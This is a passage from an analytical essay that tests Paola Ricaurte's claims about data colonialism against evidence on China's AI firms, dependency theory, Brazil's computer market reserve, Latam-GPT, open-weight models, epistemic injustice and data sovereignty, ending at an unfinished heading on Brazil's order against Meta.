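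Without such evidence, capital and compute better explain the wealth that exists now. Ricaurte claims only that data flows "contribute" to it, which they surely do, but the public evidence does not suggest that data from the Global South contributed much.

### China

China was once a standard member of the Global South and now has some of the world's leading technology firms. UNCTAD recognised in 2021 that putting China at the centre broke with the usual division between developed and developing countries. Rikap (2024), in *Intellectual monopolization on steroids*, ranks China second to the United States in the value it captures from digital technologies, ahead of Europe, but sees the structure of core and periphery as unchanged. According to Muldoon and Wu, Couldry and Mejias go further: they regard technology elites in China and the United States as the main winners, and think that "North–South,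 East–West divisions no longer matter in the same way".

China is certainly an industrialised country today, but no longer counting it as part of the South is a poor defence of Ricaurte's premise. If a country leaves the South whenever its firms succeed, the claim that wealth accumulates outside the South becomes true by definition.

China's rise doesn't establish whether a country gets rich by keeping its data, because China differs from India and the European Union in too many other ways to isolate the effect of data. China's government controls data closely and has shut out several of the largest American platforms, while India, with a similar population, let them in and has no dominant international platform of its own. But China is also much richer per person than India, and its state funds have invested an estimated $912 billion across all industries. The European Union is richer still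 and has strict data protection laws, yet it has no such platform either.

China's best AI models nearly match America's, but its leading AI firms earn far less. In March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, by Stanford HAI's measure. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models months earlier than many observers had expected. Fortune (2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in the sell-off that followed. Yet Epoch AI estimated in October that China's six leading AI firms earned about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, was on course to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

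China has a huge online population and no obvious shortage of data, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain its firms' lower revenues. Limited compute and low prices probably each explain part of the gap. Fortune reports that even large American companies have begun to use Chinese models because they are cheap and good enough. A software firm in Lagos can make the same choice, and it gains from the price competition whether or not it supplies data.

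## Technological dependence

Ricaurte's fourth premise is that data flows leave the South dependent on foreign technology that it can neither replace nor reproduce at bearable cost. Almost every country imports its phones and most of its software, so testing the premise requires a way to tell dependence from ordinary trade. For example, a software firm in Lagos that can swap an American AI model for a cheaper Chinese one relies on foreign technology, but it isn't obviously under any supplier's control. Testing the premise also requires evidence that the data flows cause the dependence.

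### What dependency theorists meant

Dependency theory emerged in Latin America in the 1960s in response to modernisation theory, which held that poor countries would grow rich by adopting Western institutions and technology. Dependency theorists argued that these countries were already part of the world economy, on terms that kept them poor. *La IA en el Sur Global* (Khauaja, 2026) describes unequal exchange as a central principle of the theory. Poor countries export raw materials and import manufactured goods of higher value, while rich countries hold the patents and skills needed to make those goods.

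In *The Structure of Dependence*, the Brazilian economist Theotonio Dos Santos (1970) gave the best-known definition of dependence, a situation in which some countries' economy "is conditioned by the development and expansion of another economy". Dominant countries can sustain their own growth, while dependent countries grow only as a reflection of that growth, which may help or hurt them in the short run. Kenya could therefore have a boom in apps that run on American platforms and still be dependent.

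Dos Santos distinguished three historical forms of dependence. In the colonial form, European merchants and states monopolised trade, land, mines and labour. In the second form, from the late nineteenth century, foreign capital financed mines and plantations that produced for rich countries. After the Second World War, multinational companies began building factories to serve the poor countries' own markets, and the dependence became technological. Companies held patents on the machinery and usually preferred to bring it in as their own investment rather than sell it, so a country could have modern factories without owning the machines or learning to build them. AI companies do something similar when they rent out access to a model over the internet, because the customer pays for each use and never receives the model.

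Dos Santos argues that this dependence sustains itself. Industry needs foreign machines, which the country must pay for in foreign currency, so it has to preserve its old export sector and welcome foreign capital, whose profits then leave. He calculated that US companies brought $5.4 billion of new capital into Latin America between 1946 and 1967 and took out $14.8 billion in profits, or about $2.70 for every dollar that came in. This ratio makes the profits look more excessive than they were, because it compares profits on everything the companies owned with only the newly arrived capital. Any profitable investment that lasts long enough pays out more than went in. Dos Santos also put the profits sent home at about 10% of the investments' book value a year, which is not exorbitant. His point about who learns to make the machines is a stronger argument than these figures.

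Dos Santos thought intermediate reforms had failed, and he wrongly predicted that dependent countries would have to choose between governments of force, which opened the way to fascism, and revolutionary governments, which opened the way to socialism. South Korea and Taiwan instead became leading makers of electronics within capitalism. Musello reports that the reading group on dependency theory concluded that Taiwan still fits the theory, because the dominant economies are growing much faster in the same sector. This is not convincing, because the world's AI companies rely on Taiwanese factories for their chips, and it is hard to imagine a country that would not count as dependent if Taiwan does.

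### Three tests

A country depends on a foreign supplier when replacing that supplier would be costly or impossible and the country has no realistic prospect of making the product itself. An importer that can easily switch suppliers is not dependent, even if it could never make the product. Denmark, for example, cannot grow bananas, but it can buy them from a dozen countries at much the same price.

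A country that relies on a foreign supplier is dependent if the supplier does not rely on it in return. The United States would struggle to replace Taiwan's chip factories, but those factories would also struggle without American designs and design software, so each side has reason not to cut the other off. Malawi's reliance on chipmakers is one-sided, because no chipmaker would be in much trouble if it lost its customers there.

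The answers differ a good deal between the layers of technology that AI needs.

| | Can a Southern customer change supplier? | At what cost? | Could its country learn to make it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | Usually, among several American and Chinese firms | Often high, because programmers must rewrite and retest software | Basic data centres, yes; a full range of services at a competitive price, rarely |
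| Advanced AI chips | Barely, since Nvidia dominates and Huawei makes far fewer | High, because software written for one maker's chips runs badly on another's | Very few countries could, and not soon |
| AI models | Yes, sometimes within days | Usually low | Adapting one, yes; training a leading one from scratch, rarely, for lack of compute |

The cost of leaving a cloud provider allows that provider to charge more than its competitors. Suppose a bank in Nairobi would have to spend $2 million to move its systems and expects to stay with its next provider for five years. Its current provider could then charge up to about $400,000 a year more than a competitor before moving becomes worthwhile. Large companies can also depend on foreign providers. Mercado Libre, Latin America's leading online marketplace, develops its own advanced technology but, as Musello notes, runs on Amazon's cloud.

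A country that can choose between two competing suppliers has more bargaining power than one that faces a monopoly. In *Flows Before Borders*, Gagliardone (2026) recalls a data centre employee in Johannesburg saying that only forty centimetres of concrete separated a Google facility from a Huawei one. South African customers can use one company's offer to get better terms from the other, unless they have built their systems around features that only one of them sells.

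Chips are the clearest case of dependence. Building a chip factory takes years even for an experienced company. When the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced an American factory in 2020, production was not due to start until 2024. A country starting from nothing would also need the specialised design software that all chipmaking requires, which a few foreign companies control.

Dependence can do harm even when the supplier never raises its price or threatens to leave. According to Gagliardone, disclosures by former Facebook employee Frances Haugen showed that Meta knew people were using its platform to fuel violence in Ethiopia's civil war. The company responded slowly and with too few resources, partly because it could not make enough money from the Ethiopian market. Ethiopians had no comparable platform to move to, and their position was worse because their data was worth little to Meta.

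### An index of digital dependence

*Digital Autonomy?* (Mayer and Lu, 2022) is the most systematic attempt to quantify a country's reliance on foreign technology. Its Digital Dependence Index runs from 0, for a country that uses no foreign digital technology, to 1, for a country with no domestic supply. The index's methodology paper, *Digital Dependence Index* (2022), sets out five indicators. The weights below are for the standard version.

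| Indicator | Weight | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade in digital goods | 1/6 | Imports divided by imports plus exports | Germany, 2010: 0.60 |
| Phones and tablets | 1/6 | Foreign brands' share of web page views | A country that uses only foreign brands: 1 |
| Trade in digital services | 1/6 | Imports divided by imports plus exports | Kenya, average of 2005–2017: 0.19 |
| Platforms | 1/6 | Foreign firms' share of use of browsers, search engines, social media and operating systems | Search engines in China, 2018: 0.03 |
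| Digital patents | 1/3 | Share of the patents granted worldwide that goes to other countries' firms | South Korea, 2019: 0.87 |

In 2019 the United States scored 0.47 on the index, China 0.58, South Korea 0.66 and Israel 0.76. The other 19 countries scored between 0.80 and 0.92. Brazil was the most dependent, followed by Australia and Saudi Arabia, which tied for second, ahead of Indonesia, Argentina and South Africa. Kenya, India, Mexico, Japan and Estonia all scored 0.80. These scores suggest a divide between a few producers and all other countries, including much of the North.

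The index is not a very good guide to poorer countries. A country whose firms receive 2% of the world's digital patents still scores 0.98 on the patent indicator, so this third of the index is close to its maximum for nearly every country. The trade indicators measure whether a country's digital trade is balanced, not whether it could do without the imports. Kenya's score of 0.19 for services means it exported about four times as much as it imported, with the average for earlier years used in place of missing 2018 and 2019 figures. If Kenya's trade in services had been balanced, its overall score would have been about 0.85 instead of 0.80. The methodology paper also acknowledges that a country can look independent simply because it uses little digital technology.

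Mayer and Lu's label for scores above 0.75, "high vulnerability", is also misleading. They take the term from the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who used it for the costs that a country would still suffer after changing its policies in response to a shock. That is close to the test of replacement cost, but the index measures foreign suppliers' share of the market. A country that bought all its keyboards from twenty foreign makers would score 1 for keyboards, even though it could easily replace any one maker. The index also gives no extra weight to critical products, although the methodology paper notes that losing chip design software would do far more damage than losing most phone apps.

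The University of Bonn's *Europe's Digital Dependence Is Rising* (2026) presents the latest edition, which covers 51 countries up to 2023. China's dependence fell by almost 11 percentage points between 2010 and 2023, and American dependence fell by 6, while Europe's rose by about half a point. Finland's rose by 13.7 points, which shows that a rich country can quickly become more dependent. Mayer and Lu (2025) conclude in *Global structures of digital dependence and the rise of technopoles* that the United States and China now have enough autonomy to use other countries' reliance on them as a weapon.

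The index's four dimensions are goods, services, platforms and patents, and none of them measures AI separately. The location of compute is more informative about dependence in AI. Most compute is in the United States, with China a distant second.

### Does the outflow of data cause it?

The case for Ricaurte's causal claim rests on a feedback loop in which use improves a product and the improvement attracts more use. A foreign search engine improves by using records of Kenyans' searches, and a Kenyan competitor without those records never gets started. This loop exists in search, maps, credit scoring and speech recognition in local languages. It cannot explain dependence on chips, because search records do not help anyone build a chip factory.

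Technological dependence also causes data flows. Using a foreign platform largely means sending it data, so a country without its own platforms will export data whether or not it wants to. Mayer and Lu write in *Digital Autonomy?* that most economies' near-total dependence on foreign platforms puts data collection in foreign hands. The order of events supports them, since Dos Santos described technological dependence in 1970, when hardly anyone's personal data crossed a border. Data flows did not start the dependence, though they may help sustain it.

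A shortage of capital and compute could explain both the data flows and the dependence. *Algocracy in the Global South* (de la Peña, Rodríguez Benavidez and Guerrero Sierra, 2025) argues that data alone gives no advantage and that the available hardware is "the ultimate determining factor". Gagliardone similarly argues that the value of data lies in the capacity to use it, which only a few large firms have, and that those firms would still have enough data if they got none from South Africa.

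Gagliardone seems right about the large firms, but the same data could matter much more to a small local competitor. A South African search company could hardly operate without data from South African searches, which Google can do without. So data can keep a challenger out even when it is nearly worthless to the company that holds it. In this case, the challenger is harmed because the incumbent has the users and doesn't share what it learns from them. The incumbent would be just as hard to challenge if it stored everything in Cape Town, so it is incidental that the data crosses a border.

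EU law has long restricted transfers of personal data to other countries, yet the University of Bonn reports that European countries depend almost entirely on foreign platforms. Legal limits on data flows have therefore not been enough to end dependence there. The effect of stopping the flow can't be judged from Europe's experience, though, because American platforms kept sending Europeans' data to the United States. Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for unlawful transfers.

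Low wages may also contribute to technological dependence. According to Musello, the Marxist dependency theorist Ruy Mauro Marini argued that paying workers in dependent countries less than their labour is worth shrinks the home market and discourages the transfer of technology that would raise productivity. Musello sees data labelling as a modern instance. If a company in Madagascar can hire people cheaply to label images, it has little reason to invest in software that does the labelling. That would keep the country dependent through its labour, even if the images came from Paris and no data about Madagascar left the country.

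If Kenya blocked all outgoing user data, it would still depend on foreign technology. Kenyans would lose access to ChatGPT, because using it means sending data abroad. Banks and hospitals with records on foreign clouds would have to find servers in Kenya, and those servers would contain imported chips. Kenyan companies would gain a captive market, and within a few years some might offer decent local search or translation if they could raise the money. But they would succeed mostly because they were protected from foreign competitors, and a government can provide that protection without any policy on data.

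### Brazil's reserved computer market

Brazil tried that kind of protection for small computers. Its military government began restricting imports in the 1970s, and a 1984 law reserved the market for Brazilian-owned firms for eight more years. Foreign companies such as IBM kept the market for large machines. The policy was a late example of import substitution, the strategy of replacing foreign manufactures with domestic ones behind trade barriers. According to Khauaja, import substitution in Latin America commonly suffered from too little technological capacity, reliance on foreign capital, and opposition from elites with ties to that capital.

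Brazilian firms learned to make computers and took a large share of the domestic market, many of them by copying foreign designs. Some became good at automating banks. One company, Scopus, wrote an operating system that worked much like Microsoft's MS-DOS. When Brazil refused to let Microsoft license MS-DOS there, the United States threatened tariffs on Brazilian goods, and Brazil then let Microsoft license a newer version. The reserve expired in 1992, after the government had turned towards free trade.

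Economists mostly regard Brazil's microcomputer policy as a costly failure. In 1995, Eduardo Luzio and Shane Greenstein compared the quality-adjusted prices of Brazilian and foreign microcomputers. They found that Brazil's industry improved rapidly but never became internationally competitive, because foreign makers were improving too. Brazilian businesses therefore paid more for worse machines, which presumably held back every industry that needed computers.

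The sociologist Peter Evans gave a more favourable account in the same year. He argued that the policy had produced a generation of Brazilian engineers and managers, as well as firms that multinational companies wanted as partners once the market opened. On this view, Brazil gained the ability to learn, which a comparison of prices does not measure.

Both accounts can be right. By the three tests, Brazil showed that it could make small computers, but at a cost its customers were no longer willing to bear, and it still imported key components. Brazil was the most dependent of the 23 countries in 2019, which suggests that the gains did not last, although it had followed other policies in the intervening 27 years. South Korea also protected its electronics firms but pushed them to export, so they had to match foreign quality. The push to export probably mattered more than the protection.

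The Brazilian case fits poorly with Ricaurte's premise because data played little part in it. Brazil depended on foreign computers before there was any large flow of personal data to stop. Its attempt to end that dependence ran into problems with cost and components, as well as American trade pressure. A country that tried to build its own AI industry today would face the same problems.

### Latam-GPT

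Latam-GPT is a cheaper attempt at autonomy. Chile's national centre for AI launched the model in February 2026 and coordinates the project, which includes institutions from across Latin America. According to Musello, its makers designed it for the Latin American context and the region's needs, but built it on Meta's Llama 3. Llama is an open-weight model, so anyone with enough compute can download its trained parameters and run it. Latin American researchers could therefore add regional material to a working model, and Meta paid for the most expensive part of the training.

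Latam-GPT could replace Meta as its supplier at a moderate cost. Meta can't switch off copies of its models that other people have already downloaded, though its licence puts conditions on their use. If Meta stopped releasing open models, the project could start again from another company's. The researchers would have to repeat the additional training, but they would keep the texts they had collected and what they had learned from the first attempt. The region still can't produce a comparable base model itself, so each new generation of Latam-GPT depends on one from outside the region.

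Latam-GPT's results should be compared with those of the best free model available at the time, rather than with those of the version of Llama it started from. If a newer Chinese model answers questions about Bolivian law or Chilean slang better without any regional training, Latam-GPT's main achievement is the expertise and the collection of texts behind it. That could still be worth the money, for the reason Evans gave in defence of Brazil's computer policy.

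Pooling resources across borders may help more than building national champions. Gagliardone describes researchers associated with Masakhane, a network that works on African languages, who train models on language families such as Nguni or Bantu instead of one language at a time. Text in one language helps a model learn related ones, so each language needs less data and compute, although the models still require imported chips.

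Ricaurte would probably see both projects as insufficient. She told Musello's reading group that escaping dependence requires a different logic, with a goal beyond development, and she considers replacing foreign actors with local ones far from enough. Dos Santos similarly distinguished manoeuvring within a dependent position from transforming it. Musello is unsure which of these Latam-GPT does. She compares it to the way Algerian revolutionaries took over radio, a colonial technology, for their own cause, but asks whether it will be enough.

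Ricaurte's point is a good one, but it concerns justice for people rather than technological dependence. A policy can achieve justice without national autonomy, or autonomy without justice. A government could run a home-grown model on domestically made chips and use it to cut people's pensions by mistake. The country would pass all three tests, but the people harmed would be no better off. A village that uses an American model to contest a mining permit depends on foreign technology and may still welcome it.

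### Open-weight models and the second supplier

Many of the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, and some, such as Kimi K3, nearly match the best American ones. A company in Nairobi or Bogotá can therefore get most of what the leading American companies offer without relying on them. How the company uses the model largely determines whether it has become less dependent or has only changed suppliers.

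Most people use a chatbot run by the company that made the model rather than downloading the model themselves, so a Chinese service creates the same kind of reliance as an American one. The provider receives their questions and can change the price, alter the model or withdraw it. Microsoft's January 2026 report on AI adoption estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot, two to four times as much as people in other regions. In Cuba, where the main American AI companies don't offer their services, DeepSeek had about half of the market. It gave Cubans an option where they would otherwise have had very little choice, but it could also cut them off.

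The maker of a downloaded model can't take it back. The owner can run it without sending any data abroad, inspect how it behaves and adapt it to local needs, but needs hardware to do so. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which requires at least two chips with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, so it needs at least seven such chips, and more to serve many users at once. A university or a bank can afford that. But the chips are nearly all foreign, and an organisation that rents them from a cloud company loses some of the independence it gained by downloading the model.

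A downloaded model also becomes outdated. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights next year, perhaps because their government forbade it or because they wanted more revenue, everyone could keep using the existing versions, but customers who needed the latest abilities would have to go back to paying for access. An old model might be good enough for years for translating forms or answering patients' routine questions, but it might be of little use within months for defending a bank against attackers who use the newest models.

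CASSIS's *Dependence on China and the US* shows that between 2000 and 2019 most countries became less dependent on the United States for digital goods and more dependent on China. Their dependence shifted but did not shrink. AI models need not follow the same course, because a customer can keep several downloaded models from rival countries at almost no cost, whereas a backup telephone network would be too expensive to build. According to Gagliardone, South Africa's surveillance systems use Huawei's facial recognition software and cameras from Hikvision, another Chinese company. This kind of dependence is harder to end, because workers would have to replace equipment on a large number of poles.

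## Epistemic dependence and epistemic injustice

A country could run its own AI models on its own chips and still have to trust foreign accounts of what is happening inside its borders. In her fifth premise, Ricaurte counts this kind of reliance as an injustice to people as knowers. But relying on others for knowledge can't be wrong in itself, because everybody does it.

### When relying on experts goes wrong

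The philosopher Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, writes that he believes smoking causes lung cancer although he has none of the evidence, only good reason to think that other people have it. He argues that this is rational, and that somebody who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder beliefs. Experts also rely on evidence that other people have. One of his examples is a physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their team had arrived at a given number.

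Hardwig allows some exceptions. A layperson may refuse to believe an expert who is biased, lying or covering for colleagues, and can't sensibly defer to anyone without some way of identifying the experts. Hardwig adds that bias matters less among experts, because their peers will catch it. That seems to explain why most dependence is harmless. A patient who can't judge a diagnosis can ask a second doctor, and so relies on a profession whose members correct one another.

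This protection can fail because nobody can check the answer. Suppose a foreign company that tracks phones tells Malawi's government how many people left the countryside last year. If only the company has the records, no second expert can repeat the calculation. The example is plausible, since Ricaurte writes that the big data companies now have more data than nation states and more capacity to analyse it. The company could solve the problem by giving Malawi's statisticians a copy, wherever it kept the original.

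People may also know that an answer is wrong but be unable to correct it, as happened to Walter Ferguson when a computer error cost him his pension. Or they may have no say in which questions anyone asks. For example, the phone company will count migrants if a donor pays for it, but may never count the villages that lost their only clinic.

### Academic dependency

The complaint about who chooses the questions predates data platforms. Syed Farid Alatas, a sociologist at the National University of Singapore, applies dependency theory to scholarship. *Intellectual and Structural Challenges to Academic Dependency* (Alatas, 2008) defines academic dependency much as Dos Santos defined economic dependency, as a condition in which some scholarly communities grow only as a reflection of the growth of others. The dependent communities rely on the leading ones for ideas, the journals and books that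 carry them, educational technology, research aid and investment, and jobs.

Alatas also describes a division of labour in which scholars in the United States, Britain and France produce theory, compare cases, and study other countries as well as their own. Scholars elsewhere mostly do empirical work on single cases in their own countries. His father, Syed Hussein Alatas, coined the term "captive mind" for a scholar who imitates Western social science uncritically, even in choosing which problems to study. He thought that scholars in former colonies had accepted the hegemony of Western social science "willingly with confident enthusiasm". It is hard to test whether a mind is captive, since a Kenyan economist may use an American method because it is a good one. It is more practical to look at who chooses the research topics and who funds the work.

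According to a critical reply, *Academic Dependency* (Global Dialogue, 2011), the sociologist Piotr Sztompka dismissed academic dependency as a mere reflection of deeper divisions in a globalised society. Money certainly explains a lot of this dependency. *Dependency, Data and Decolonisation* (Reddyhoff, 2022) cites UNESCO figures showing that Britain spends $43.8 billion a year on research and development, while Uganda spends $114.5 million. Britain has 4,227 researchers per million inhabitants, compared with 27 in Uganda. But Alatas regards Japan, a very rich country, as peripheral in social science, so wealth can't be the whole explanation.

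Reddyhoff finds a similar division of labour in research partnerships, where Southern researchers often collect the data while Northern ones analyse it and get the publications. The AirQo project in Kampala is a partial exception. It uses machine learning to calibrate cheap air pollution sensors against expensive ones, so that residents can see how bad the air is near their homes. A Ugandan professor leads the project, and over 80% of the team is Ugandan. The team chose the question and can check its results against the expensive sensors, although it initially depended on a Google grant. Reddyhoff's own university, Sheffield, is a partner in AirQo, so this account may be rather favourable.

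### Fricker's two kinds of injustice

People can depend on others for knowledge without being wronged. The philosopher Miranda Fricker gave the term "epistemic injustice" its current meaning and described two main kinds. In testimonial injustice, a hearer believes a speaker less because of prejudice (Fricker, 2007, *Testimonial Injustice*). In hermeneutical injustice, a community lacks the concepts to make sense of what happens to a marginalised group, so the group's members struggle to explain their experience to others or even to themselves. The standard example is a woman whose boss harassed her before the term "sexual harassment" existed.

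An official who trusts the computer over a pensioner gives the pensioner too little credibility. But if the official would have disbelieved anybody, as may be the case, there was no prejudice and so no testimonial injustice on Fricker's definition. Perrine, in *Prejudice, Harming Knowers, and Testimonial Injustice*, suggests that people can be harmed as knowers without any prejudice. This account fits automated decisions better, but it also counts much ordinary bureaucratic carelessness as injustice.

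The concept of hermeneutical injustice applies when outsiders design the categories. If a land database has fields for private and state ownership but none for land that a village holds in common, the village will appear to have no claim to that land.

*Epistemic Injustice* (2014), MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on Fricker's work, also lists a distributive kind of epistemic injustice, in which goods such as education or information are distributed unfairly. Much of what critics call epistemic injustice in AI seems to be of this kind, because they object that a system gives some people worse information than others.

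### Local news in Latin America

Unequal information is easier to measure than prejudice. In *Web search in Latin America* (November 2026), Kerche, Hafner and colleagues studied what happens to local news when people switch from a search engine to an AI model that searches the web. They turned each of 1,901 news events from nine countries in April and May 2025 into an everyday question. They then made 49,207 requests to three search engines and four language models, in English and in the local language, with the user's location set to either the country concerned or the United States.

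For local users, who asked in their own language from their own country, 41.3% of the news outlets the search engines returned were domestic. The table gives each model's difference from the average search engine in percentage points. "Tourists" asked in English from inside the country. The last column shows the variety of outlets, so a system that drew evenly on 20 outlets for one country's news would score 20.

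| System | Domestic share, local users | Domestic share, tourists | Variety of outlets, local users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −3.6 | +5.9 | 16.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −9.2 | +1.0 (not significant) | 29.2 |
| Grok 3 | −9.5 | −7.6 | 42.3 |
| Perplexity Sonar | −11.6 | −3.7 | 18.4 |
| Google | | | 24.3 |
| Yahoo | | | 44.9 |
| Bing | | | 53.6 |

About 59% of the outlets that the search engines gave local users were foreign, compared with between 62% and 70% for the models. Most of the imbalance therefore existed before the models, but the increase is not trivial, since a local user who switched from a search engine to Perplexity would lose more than a quarter of the domestic news.

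Local users were the only group that got a smaller share of domestic news from every model than from the search engines. GPT-4o mini gave tourists a larger share. Kerche and colleagues also conclude that the models generally draw on a less diverse set of outlets. This holds for English questions about a single country, but for local users, Grok and Claude both used a wider range of outlets than Google, the most popular search engine.

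The ideal domestic share is not 100%. Of the 1,901 events, 771 involved more than one country, and a question about the deportation of Venezuelans from Texas will naturally lead to American newspapers. Some events hardly belong in the study. The sample questions include one about weekend festivities in the American Midwest, filed under Mexico, and one about a hostage held by Hamas, filed under Brazil. Such cases probably lower the 41.3% but shouldn't affect the comparison much, because every system got the same questions. Foreign coverage can also be a useful check on domestic coverage, particularly in Venezuela, where the government has blocked many independent news sites.

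Countries with more websites under their own domain generally had a higher domestic share, and only Brazil and Argentina averaged above 50% on every system. This is hard to reconcile with Ricaurte's premise. Readers in small countries get foreign accounts of their own affairs partly because little local material is online, not because too much of it has gone to industrialised countries. Sending more local reporting to the companies that build these systems would probably help.

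### Writing suggestions in India

People also depend on others for the words they use to describe their own lives. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested whether AI changes those words. The study recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans from Prolific, a website for paid online tasks. Everyone wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Of the 118 participants, 65 were randomly assigned to see suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, which they could accept by pressing a key.

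The AI suggestions saved both groups time. The average writing time per text fell by 35% for Indians, from 278 seconds to 180, and by 30% for Americans, from 232 seconds to 161. The difference between the two reductions was not statistically significant. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless write that Americans gained more efficiency, because they gained more from each suggestion they accepted. The suggestions supplied about 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans', so the Indians used more AI-written text for a similar saving in time.

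Their style shifted as well. The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale with a maximum of 1, when both writers had AI. The suggestions moved Indian writing towards unaided American writing more than the reverse, though both effects were small. A simple program correctly identified the writer's nationality for 90.6% of texts written without AI and 83.5% of those written with it. For the emails, which mentioned no food or festivals that might reveal nationality, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, not far above chance.

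One Indian participant who wrote without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, while another who had AI suggestions gave a more generic account of lights, sweets and family gatherings. GPT-4o always suggested pizza or sushi first as a favourite food and Christmas first as a festival, but few people accepted these suggestions. Five of the 36 Indians with AI wrote about Christmas, compared with three of the 24 without.

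The evidence for the shift is weaker than it appears from the statistics, because the similarity tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent although the same people wrote them. The participants also earned a flat $2, which gave them a reason to accept whatever text let them finish the task. Outside the experiment, an Indian who writes to an American client may want to sound American. The shift is a loss mainly when writers don't want it or don't notice it, and the experiment did not measure either.

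### Do better answers reduce dependence?

Both studies used models that are now old. Newer ones work better in more languages, and people who have never lived near a library or a specialist can ask them almost anything. Kerche and colleagues report that AI use among Latin American adults grew by over 20% between 2025 and 2026, so evidently many people there find it worthwhile. Someone in Ferguson's position could now ask a model to explain the pension rules and draft an appeal, which would make him less dependent on the officials who got it wrong.

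Without AI, many people in the South would have no expert to consult, which is a good reason to doubt that it leaves people there worse informed overall. But an accurate answer doesn't give users any control over how the system produced it.

Kerche and colleagues argue that better language skills may not fix a model's choice of news sources, because it can write perfect Spanish and still pick American newspapers. They cite an experiment in which web search made Google's Gemini slightly more accurate about local cultures but also more likely to choose stereotyped answers. A developer could probably raise the share of local news by telling its model to prefer local outlets, but then a company in California would be deciding how much Peruvian news Peruvians see. That decision would be difficult to check from Peru. The European Union designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026,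 which allows approved researchers to request data from OpenAI, but only to study risks within the EU.

Users can check an answer by comparing several models, but this helps less if the models learned from the same web pages and rely on the same search engines. In the news study, all four models gave local users less domestic news.

*Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) presents a test of what four models know about AI in different countries, with scoring that separates confident fabrication from an honest refusal to answer. Fabrication can do more damage because a user who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, whereas a convincing made-up figure may end up in a ministry's report. The test takes its correct answers from a database whose sources include Stanford University, the World Bank and the polling company Ipsos, so even an attempt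 to find out whether models know enough about the South relies heavily on institutions in the North. The database's polling on public attitudes to AI covers only about 35 countries.

The Portuguese sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos sees a problem beyond accuracy. In *AI and the Epistemologies of the South*, Santos (2024) argues that AI treats questions that can't be put in scientific terms, such as whether our ancestors accompany us through life, as irrelevant or incomprehensible. This is wrong about today's chatbots, which will discuss ancestors at length. His point about oral knowledge is better. What Indigenous people know about a rainforest may not be written down anywhere, in which case a model can't learn it from the web. Santos sees some freedom in keeping such knowledge unrecorded, but he admits that communities that do so will face further discrimination.

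Better chatbot answers probably reduce the harm from dependence but deepen the dependence. As a chatbot's summaries of Bolivian politics become more reliable, Bolivians have less reason to visit the newspapers that did the original reporting. Kerche and colleagues worry that those newspapers will lose subscriptions and advertising. The effect should be small for now, since only 10% of people across 48 countries used chatbots for news in a survey they cite, up from 7% a year earlier. If it grows, Bolivian reporters, who are best placed to catch a model's mistakes about their country, may lose their jobs.

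### María Salguero's map

In Mexico, a citizen had to collect the first-hand evidence herself. María Salguero, a geophysicist and activist, built an online map of femicides (killings of women because of their gender) committed since 2016. She read press reports every day and recorded details such as the victim's age, how she died and her relationship to the killer. According to Ricaurte, the map had more than 3,800 cases in January 2018, while the official count was 1,500.

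Ricaurte doesn't say whether the two counts cover the same period or use the same definition. Salguero's categories include probable femicides and killings of trans women, and prosecutors may have filed some of the same deaths as ordinary homicides, so part of the gap could come from classification. That would still be harmful, because a state that files femicides as homicides hides how many there are. Salguero's count was also incomplete, since she could include only deaths reported in the press.

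The harm here came from missing data, and the Mexican state was responsible. Ricaurte reports that official bodies sometimes failed to record deaths and disappearances, withheld what they had, or released it years later, while Mexico had a reputation for open government. Families seeking justice had no reliable figures and no easy way to correct the official ones. This is a clear case of epistemic injustice, but it did not require a foreign company to take anything from Mexico. It supports her argument about governments colonising their own populations much better than it supports her premise about data flows.

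The remedy was to collect more data, under the control of someone who wanted it for the victims' sake. Salguero used free mapping software from Ushahidi, an organisation that began in Kenya, so she didn't need a large American platform. But she relied on Mexican reporters, who work in one of the most dangerous countries for journalists. Ricaurte cites a count of 55 journalists killed during Enrique Peña Nieto's presidency. If local papers close, because of this violence or because chatbots have taken their readers, a map like Salguero's will miss more deaths, and language models won't be able to supply the missing records.

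## State control of data and free-flow trade rules

The Mexican government's failure to count murdered women is a good reason not to trust governments with data unconditionally. But governments are also the only bodies that can legally force a foreign company to change what it does with people's records. Their authority to decide how others collect and use data from or about their country is known as data sovereignty. (Indigenous peoples claim a data sovereignty of their own, sometimes against the state.)

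Governments exercise this authority mainly in three ways. They can legally require companies to store or process certain data inside the country, which is called data localisation. India's central bank, for example, has required payment companies since 2018 to store records of Indian payments in India. Governments can also limit transfers, allowing data to leave only for approved destinations or with approved safeguards, as EU law does. Finally, they can enforce data protection law to stop a company from using personal data for a particular purpose, wherever its servers are.

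| Tool | Which of Ricaurte's premises it could change | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Direction of flows, because fewer records leave | Foreign ownership of platforms, clouds and chips |
| Limits on transfer | Dispossession, because people keep some legal protection abroad | Who profits from the data |
| Enforcement | Dispossession, because people regain some control over use | Who owns the technology and who profits |

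None of these tools would do much to reduce the concentration of wealth. Localisation brings a country some construction work and electricity sales, but if Amazon owns the data centre, most of the profit still goes to Amazon. The tools would not end epistemic dependence either, because a local server does not by itself give Malawi's statisticians access to a phone company's records.

### Brazil's order against Meta

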